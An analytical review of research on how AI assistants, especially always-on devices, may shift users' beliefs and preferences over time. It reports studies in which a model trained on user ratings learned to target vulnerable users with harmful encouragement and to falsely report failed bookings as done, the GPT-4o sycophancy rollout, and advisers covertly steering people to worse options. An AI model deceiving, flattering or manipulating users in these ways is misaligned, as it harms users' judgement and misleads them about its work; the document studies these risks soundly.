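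A voice assistant may steer its user towards a goal the user didn't choose, which makes it a less reassuring example than Google Maps, where the driver enters the destination. *Taming Digital Influence*, a thesis on European competition law, argues, with voice assistants as one of its cases, that hypernudging can help powerful firms favour their own services.

### Rosenberg's control loop

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, bases his argument on who sets the system's goal, and he uses a thermostat as his model. A homeowner sets a target temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the controller switches the heater on or off until the room reaches the target. Rosenberg then replaces the house with a person and the target temperature with an "influence objective" that a sponsor has paid for, such as getting the wearer of smart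 glasses to buy a certain car. Cameras, microphones and perhaps a heart-rate monitor measure the wearer, and generative AI is the controller. The system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

In Rosenberg's main example, a man wearing augmented-reality glasses sits in a coffeehouse and overhears a couple praising their new car. The couple is computer-generated, and the system tracks the man's attention through his gaze and pupils. The couple talks more about performance when his attention rises at the mention of the engine, and changes the subject when it drops at the sound system. He is shaping the conversation without knowing it. Rosenberg adds that the two sides are badly matched, because the system has a profile of the man and a record of what has worked on him before, while he can't read the couple's emotions, because they have none. The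 same system may also appear to him tomorrow as a different person.

He concludes that wearable AI is more like a prosthetic than a tool, because it takes in what people do and feeds back output that changes what they do next. In a shorter essay, Rosenberg (2026) proposes banning such feedback loops except in medical, health and educational uses where the person has explicitly asked for help with the goal.

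The coffeehouse scenario is imaginary and requires more convincing graphics than current smart glasses offer, but the loop itself would need only a voice in an earbud. The thermostat comparison is the weaker part of the argument. A thermometer measures temperature accurately and a heater reliably warms a room, whereas a persuader has to guess at its target's state of mind, and its arguments may have no effect.

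### Testing the loop

The attempt to influence is the best established of the four steps. Salvi and colleagues showed that a chatbot with a seller's objective can change what people choose within one conversation.

The closest test of the detection step is a small experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before the participants learned about this, they rated the sensing version 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary version 2.33. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

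This looks like Rosenberg's loop, but the two versions differed in their instructions as well as their data. The sensing version also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which may have been enough to make it more persuasive. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately. In a preliminary check, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's replies when it had both the data and an instruction to use it, but in only 3 percent when it had the data alone, so at least this model generally needed the instruction.

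The adjustment step has the most evidence against it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. One method used a second model, trained on personal data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. A similar selection method without the personal data made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, and a simple instruction to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points. So a persuader that supplied plenty of facts but knew nothing about Ruth would change her political opinions nearly as much as one that had studied her.

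Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to a different type of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones. A device that misreads its wearer could therefore lose influence by personalising. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a longer trial in which personalisation did not make a chatbot more appealing.

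Personalisation may still matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict partly because studies personalise in different ways, and most use only demographics or existing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models some personal details and a short written reflection, which is far less than months of someone's conversations, sleep and purchases. Their chatbots also responded to what people said whether or not they were personalised, and conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message. Adjusting to live objections may be part of the reason, although the conversations also contained more material. The idea that a long personal record would make such conversations much more persuasive is still conjecture, and Li and colleagues also call their version of the tighter loop a hypothesis.

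Repetition, the last step in the loop, can weaken the influence. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026), people watched AI-made videos of themselves with a fitter body exercising well. Over four weeks they kept performing better than a comparison group, but their improvement slowed after two weeks as they got used to the videos. In an earlier one-week test, encouragement in a clone of the person's own voice had no significant effect. The paper also cites a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38 percent of participants continued after the first week.

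People can limit an assistant's influence by muting the speaker or leaving the glasses in a drawer. Other people can also contradict it; Ruth's sister, for example, may tell her that the car is overpriced. But these limits don't protect everyone equally. The people who keep a device on are probably those who find it most useful or most persuasive, so when others stop using it, the number of people it influences may fall more than its effect on those who remain. Someone who lives alone also has fewer people around to contradict it.

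## When is changing a user a failure of alignment?

Every useful assistant changes its user, so change alone can't be a failure of alignment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly to influence their users.

People's preferences are still forming when they come to an assistant. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology and economics to argue that preferences have layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and general values. Every layer changes over time, and people form their preferences partly by acting. For example, after choosing between two things they felt unsure about, people often value the one they picked more than they did before. A rule against influencing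 preferences would forbid nearly every suggestion an assistant could make.

Alignment depends on the user's own informed judgement. But if the assistant has changed the user, it's unclear whether the user's judgement from before or after the change should count.

### Sixty evenings

Suppose Ruth's assistant suggests either a walk or a video each evening for 60 evenings. At the start, a walk suggestion is worth 6 points to her and a video suggestion 4, averaged over the evenings when she follows it and those when she ignores it. Sixty video suggestions change her taste so that she values video at 8 and walks at 3. For simplicity, 60 walk suggestions leave her taste unchanged. She accepts 40 percent of walk suggestions and 70 percent of video suggestions.

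| What counts | 60 walk suggestions | 60 video suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's preferences at the start | 360 | 240 |
| Her preferences after 60 videos | 180 | 480 |
| Her preferences on each evening as it comes | 360 | about 360 |
| Number of suggestions accepted | 24 | 42 |

"Maximise the user's preferences" doesn't settle the choice between walks and video, because walks score higher by Ruth's earlier preferences and video scores higher by her later ones. The third row assumes that her taste for video rises steadily from 4 to 8. The average is 6, so video ties with walks. The tie ends on evening 61, when another video is worth 8 to her, while another walk would be worth 6 if she hadn't changed. An assistant that plans far enough ahead would therefore accept some dull evenings early on to make her easier to please later.

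Carroll and colleagues put this problem into mathematical form. The usual model of a decision-making AI system is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world. If R_θ(t) is the score that a person in state θ would give to step t, the system could maximise any of these sums over H steps:

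- initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(t), where the person at the start scores every step
- real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(t), where she scores each step as she is at that moment
- final reward: Σ R_θ_H(t), where the person at the end scores every step

They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to use the final reward. However, using it lets the assistant choose the preferences by which Ruth will judge the outcome. After sixty videos, she would score them at 480, while after sixty walks she would score the walks at 360, so the assistant picks video. In either case, she would look back and agree that she got the better option.

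Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising real-time reward. Standard training of language models on human ratings resembles maximising final reward, since people rate a response after reading it. One of their examples shows the danger of real-time reward. Bob hates conspiracy material and scores the first piece at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later piece at +100. Over more than two steps, converting him maximises real-time reward.

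Fixing the initial preferences causes a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Ruth had started out as a devoted video watcher, the assistant would keep her one and steer her back if she began to enjoy walking. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

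Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Ruth, because a walk beats a video by 6 to 4 on the first evening. But it encourages clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and damages the user's trust later. Only planning further ahead would take that damage into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or can be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if every version of the person that the assistant could bring about rates it at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. Suppose Ruth's old and new preferences both give a quiet evening without suggestions 5 points, or 300 points over sixty evenings. Sixty walks then fail by her new preferences and sixty videos fail by her old ones, but a mixture of 33 walks and 27 videos passes, with 306 points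 by her old preferences and 315 by her new ones. If a quiet evening gets 6 points, no mixture passes and the assistant has to stay silent.

ParetoUD suits an always-on assistant in one respect, because the device can always stay silent. But ParetoUD requires knowing how Ruth would score her evenings in states of mind she has never been in. Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows this, and point out that the problem remains unsolved even then.

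The scores also can't show whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. If the videos were piano lessons and Ruth had never tried an instrument, the rise from 4 to 8 could mean she had discovered something she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a related case, in which a film viewer is still finding out which films they like, so their early choices are poor evidence of what they want. Finding out what one likes differs from a preference shift, in which what a person wants changes, but both would raise Ruth's score by the same amount.

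### Training on approval

A system trained on acceptance can pick video without resolving any of this, because 42 is more than 24. It would do so from the first evening, when Ruth still prefers walks.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been trained by its developer to avoid harmful answers. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. Others wanted to book a trip, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

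In a more realistic version of the therapy-style chats, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

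The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

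No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would be rewarded. The conversations were only one or two turns long. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so the experiments don't show that a model can learn a strategy lasting months. The targeting result probably matters most for always-on devices. The model needed only a few lines of background to identify the 2 percent of users it targeted, and a device that hears someone's evenings at home would have much more information about them.

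A milder case affected real users five months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal alongside other changes, and together these weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It also saw cases in which memory made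 the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's self-image.

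These results are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues. Yang and colleagues studied small models and prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas a company that trains on live feedback lets the model learn what works on particular kinds of people. This suggests that ignoring users' ratings wouldn't stop a home assistant from flattering them, and that training it on what users accept could also lead it to target flattery at particular kinds of people.

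### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in actual use. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these conditions holds:

1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
2. their value judgements are not authentically their own
3. their actions don't fit their values

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they care more about nature. It could also leave their beliefs and values intact but draft a public comment on their behalf that misstates their position.

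The definition deliberately excludes harmless changes. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has lost a skill, but Sharma and colleagues count this as disempowerment only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to screen and grade 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some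 kind, but less than 1 percent of those on software did.

In some conversations, there was evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written. They regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

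Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had gone wrong. People seem to give lower ratings to conversations they regret, and they can't regret adopting a false belief while they still hold it. Such ratings would therefore provide some training signal about bad messages but almost none about false beliefs.

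This doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little, so selecting answers this way neither promoted disempowerment nor did much to prevent it.

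The study's main weakness as evidence on cumulative influence is that it treats each conversation separately. The roughly 1,100 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs could have come from 1,100 people or from a hundred who kept returning. The rates also can't be applied to a kitchen display, where most remarks concern traffic and garage doors, although the display also picks up the family matters that were riskiest in the study.

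### Hidden influence

Another approach is to ask how a change came about, regardless of which version of the person is right. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes options, both openly. Deception is one kind of manipulation, because it uses a false belief to steer someone without their noticing. Some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but think that putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, though its benefits may justify it.

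The strongest counterexample is open manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a case in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. After a stressful event she relapses, and he gets the job. Susser and colleagues would call this attempted manipulation at most, on the grounds that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. But she relapsed even though she knew what he was doing. Similarly, in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books, a label and a warning barely reduced the chatbot's effect.

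Requiring intent is just as awkward for AI systems. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target gullible users, though nobody instructed it to. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, and in a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he recasts carelessness as indifference. On this view, a manipulator may plan carefully but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This describes a system that selects its remarks by how often people accept them. The definition may also be too broad, since a designer who picks a chime because people notice it isn't revealing reasons either.

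A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person can assess, whether or not the influence is secret or intended. The chime is not manipulative if it only draws attention to a traffic warning that Ruth can check. The colleague with the drinks is manipulative, and so is an assistant that has learned to suggest videos when Ruth is too tired to think about the suggestion. How much harm manipulation does is a separate question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

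### Endorsement on reflection

A change might also be acceptable if the person would approve of it after thinking it over with good information. Kanwal and Tran include this reflective endorsement among their conditions for acceptable influence. The standard is attractive because it allows growth, such as Ruth's discovery of the piano, which she would approve of. The influence on the users who regretted their messages would fail it, because they did not approve.

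It fails when the influence changes the standards a person uses to reflect. Once converted, Bob would endorse the conspiracy videos on reflection. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who acted on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Better information might correct Bob's false beliefs, but it wouldn't settle Ruth's case, because she already knows all about walks and videos and still scores walks at 3 and videos at 8.

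Asking the earlier Ruth instead brings back the problem of lock-in. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on what caused the change, for example whether the later preference came from weighing all the information. Endorsement therefore needs a separate test of how the change came about. It would help to ask Ruth in advance whether she accepts this kind of influence, because approval she gives after the assistant has changed her raises its own problems of consent.

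### True beliefs and open options

Accuracy is the easiest standard to check. If the display shows heavy traffic, anyone can look at a map. But someone can steer a person without saying anything false. Everything the colleague said about the pleasures of drinking may have been true, and Ruth's assistant could make all 60 video suggestions without a false statement. Sharma and colleagues' definition therefore also needs its conditions about values and actions.

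The remaining standard is that the user must still be able to choose otherwise. On a weak reading, this permits almost anything. Nothing stops Ruth from going for a walk on evening 61, but she no longer cares to. On a stronger reading, she must be able to return to walking without much effort if she wants to, which would at least limit the damage from a mistake.

A strict rule that an assistant must keep a user's options open would forbid some help that users deliberately ask for. In the strongest counterexample, from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would take away an option, but she made the arrangement because she didn't trust her later self.

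Each standard fails in some cases, so it makes sense to use them for different purposes. Falsehood and manipulation can count against an influence even when the user is content. We can then judge the remaining changes by whether the user endorses them, and making changes easy to reverse guards against errors in all of these judgements. This approach identifies which facts matter, but it doesn't provide a formula.

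Suppose Ruth told the assistant in January that she wanted to walk more, but it learned from the suggestions she accepted to offer videos at half past nine, when she was too tired to resist. That is a failure of alignment, even if she now loves the videos. If she had instead injured her knee and asked for help staying off it, and the assistant had suggested videos for that reason and told her so, the same 60 suggestions could have served her well. She would end up scoring video at 8 in both cases, so we couldn't distinguish them by asking how satisfied she is now.

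## Does repeated contact with AI change what people believe?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a chatbot can change someone's opinion in one sitting. An always-on assistant would more often influence people through short remarks, spread over months and mixed in with ordinary help. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the effects of such remarks accumulate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

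The most direct test so far comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a version that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary version. The third also used the ordinary version, but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

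Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Someone in the middle of the group would move past between 1 and 2 percent of the others with the smaller shift and about 14 percent with the larger one. Even in a trial of this size, an effect of 0.034 is hard to tell apart from zero.

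The researchers preregistered the trial, fixing their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the most striking analysis afterwards. More importantly, the people in the covert group chose what to talk about, as they would at home. In most earlier experiments, researchers assigned people to a persuasive conversation.

The average effect may be small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. In that case, a few people could still have been strongly affected. The average would be about the same if one person in ten had heard arguments as effective as those in the open conversation and the other nine had heard none. Alternatively, most people may have heard the arguments but been little affected because they came up in answers about something else.

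Forgetting probably accounts for part of the gap too. In their earlier British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of a chatbot's immediate effect remained after a month, a loss of about 3 percent a day. If the covert remarks together were as powerful as one open conversation, were spread evenly over the 56 days and faded at that rate, about half of their effect would remain at the end, or roughly 0.18 standard deviations. The measured effect was a fifth of that, so forgetting alone can't explain the gap.

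Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### If the device can raise the subject

That conclusion is less certain for an assistant that speaks first. It can bring up economic policy without waiting for Ruth to ask, and it can detect when the subject comes up on the radio or in a conversation with her sister.

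How much this matters depends on how often the topic comes up without prompting. Suppose it came up four times per person in eight weeks. A kitchen display that mentioned it every morning would bring it up 56 times, or 14 times as often. If the effects simply added up, the total would be about 0.48 standard deviations, more than the effect of the open conversation. If the topic came up 20 times without prompting, the total from the display would be only about 0.1. Both frequencies are hypothetical, but they show why a small average effect from a chatbot doesn't set a firm upper limit on the effect of a device that raises topics more often.

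The effects of repeated messages probably wouldn't simply add up. Ruth would hear the same points repeatedly and soon notice that her display was promoting a view on tax. She could then argue, ignore it or mute it. An assistant can only stay unnoticed if it limits how much it tries to persuade her, because more persuasion is easier to recognise. Salvi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiment with sponsored books, where a chatbot instructed to hide its persuasion sold fewer of them.

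The eight-week trial was also narrow because it covered only one economic policy. People hear about such policies from the news, politicians and friends, so a chatbot is only one source among many. Ruth has fewer other sources on how well she slept, whether she seemed tense in a meeting or which garage overcharges, so an assistant might influence those beliefs more easily. It might also influence them less, since she has direct experience of her own sleep and none of fiscal policy. We can't tell which from the trial.

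### Influence that users don't notice

Some evidence covers products and personal matters, but it comes from single consultations. In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden instruction to steer people towards a worse option. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, each with one good option and three inferior ones. Under its instructions, the adviser earned 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular inferior option and none if they preferred the good one.

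Misaligned advisers shifted people's preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Yet between 76 and 87 percent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with about 98 percent for the neutral adviser on purchases and 87 percent on personal problems. A satisfaction survey would have shown a difference, but one too small to reveal that the misaligned advisers were steering people towards worse options. Giving an adviser the wrong goal was enough to cause the shift, and adding a set of known manipulation tactics did not reliably increase it.

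These effects are much larger than the one from eight weeks of covert argument, and differences between the situations probably explain much of the gap. Here, people had come for advice and exchanged at least ten turns with an adviser that had their personality profile. They had presumably never thought about the options before, so they had no settled opinion to defend. Ruth is in much the same position if she asks her display which tracker to buy, but not if it remarks on trackers while she is making toast.

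Writing assistants are a closer example of influence that happens in passing, because the user is busy with something else. Williams-Ceci and co-authors (2026) ran two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about contested social issues with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. The tool only suggested the next few words, which people could accept or ignore, but their own attitudes moved towards the favoured side. Most were unaware of the slant and of its effect on them.

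An always-on assistant would have similar opportunities to influence Ruth's views when it drafts a reply to her sister or summarizes her day. She may come to hold a view partly because it appears in a message under her name. But the writers in these experiments reported their attitudes soon after the task, so the results don't show what happens after a hundred drafts. The effects could accumulate, fade between messages, or cancel out if the slant varies.

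A model's slant doesn't always change opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue a side with models that gave information with whatever political leaning they already had. Only the instructed models changed people's opinions. For the informational models, the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would interest them. People may find it easier to distance themselves from a slanted answer than from slanted words in their own letter, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

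Some AI influence changes how sure people are without changing their answer, so both researchers and users miss it. Someone who goes from 90 to 60 percent sure, for example, still gives the same yes-or-no answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge facts and opinions on a sliding scale before and after reading an AI reply. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most overall. Highly confident replies also moved people along the scale, but reversed fewer of their opinions.

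AI may weaken people's beliefs more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to make people less confident in their political views did so for up to 21 days, but chatbots instructed to make people more confident failed. An assistant that keeps questioning its user's beliefs might therefore affect the user's confidence more than one that keeps agreeing, at least on the political topics in that experiment.

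### How AI beat champion debaters

The open conversation in the eight-week trial had a large effect, and other researchers have compared this kind of persuasion with that of expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

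The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts and moved opinions by 9.7 points, but AI still moved opinions by about 4 points more than they did.

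The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive mostly because it made more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

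This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate claims as the cause, because the limit also changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages. *Just the Facts* (2026) found an apparently conflicting result in conversations about conspiracy theories. Asking the AI to be concise halved the number of words and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of effect. Barring the AI from using evidence or reasoned counterargument did weaken its effect. The results of the two experiments can both be right, because going from 26 claims to 18 is a much smaller cut than going from 37 to 12, and each extra claim may add less than the one before.

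AI can persuade people with false claims as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both versions substantially changed average belief, and people who talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the damage, which is encouraging, but someone has to know that a correction is needed.

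The listener's behaviour also affects whether their beliefs change. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade something they thought wouldn't change its position. People may likewise not bother to contradict a smart speaker in their kitchen, though someone who treats the assistant as a companion might argue with it as they would with a friend.

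The AI was also better at getting donations. An AI system and fundraisers from a British canvassing firm each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for before. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 gave their opinions a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the fundraising experiment made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

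The remaining 1.9 points are a small effect, but larger than the earlier follow-up would suggest. If opinions kept returning at 3 percent a day, almost nothing would be left after ten months. Most of a change seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different models and people. If it is right, however, forgetting doesn't fully protect someone from repeated persuasion, because each conversation may have a small lasting effect. A single conversation with a late follow-up can't show whether a twentieth conversation would have as much lasting effect as the first.

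### Can it do this out loud?

All these experiments used typed messages or chatbots, so they are weaker evidence about devices that people listen to. One of the AI's 294-word replies would take about two minutes to hear at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A person can skim a long message on a screen for the best points, but few people would listen to a smart speaker recite ten facts about pensions. If AI is more persuasive than human experts because it gives more information, most of that advantage should disappear in speech. It would still be persuasive, since the slowed-down AI matched coached debaters.

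An experiment with phone calls confirms that an AI voice can change opinions. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI system call about 4,300 Americans and argue with them about defence spending or aid to the poor. Software turned each person's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote an answer, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. On average, people moved towards the AI's position after only two or three minutes. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and opinions changed more on defence spending than on aid to the poor. Век reports no effect size, so the result can't be used to estimate how much less persuasive AI is in speech than in text.

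The closest evidence for wearables is still the small virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, which used spoken conversations. Participants chose topics on which they already held a clear position, stated their view first and pressed a button to send each reply, so the device never spoke uninvited. No experiment seems to have measured people's beliefs over weeks of wearing a smart watch or glasses, or living with a smart speaker.

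### Why elections don't show it

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was influencing people outside the laboratory, in the 2026 American midterm elections, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet in key races the Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 percent of them. Only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters texted. The essay also notes that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them drew much engagement from real audiences.

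Tadepalli concludes that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", on people who have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views strongly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the hard part is getting someone's attention.

The election results are weak evidence. An AI-generated advert is a fixed message, whereas the experiments found the largest effects in conversation. Many things affect an election, so a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed. The reply rate is also ambiguous, because campaigns used AI texting largely to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But the reply rate does show how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot at length.

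Researchers who report large effects don't really dispute this. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to get from people outside a paid survey. Kalla, who worked on the eight-week trial, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found that leading models outperformed standard campaign adverts in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The two results are compatible because the survey experiments measured how an argument affects people who hear it, while the eight-week trial measured what happens when people choose their own conversations.

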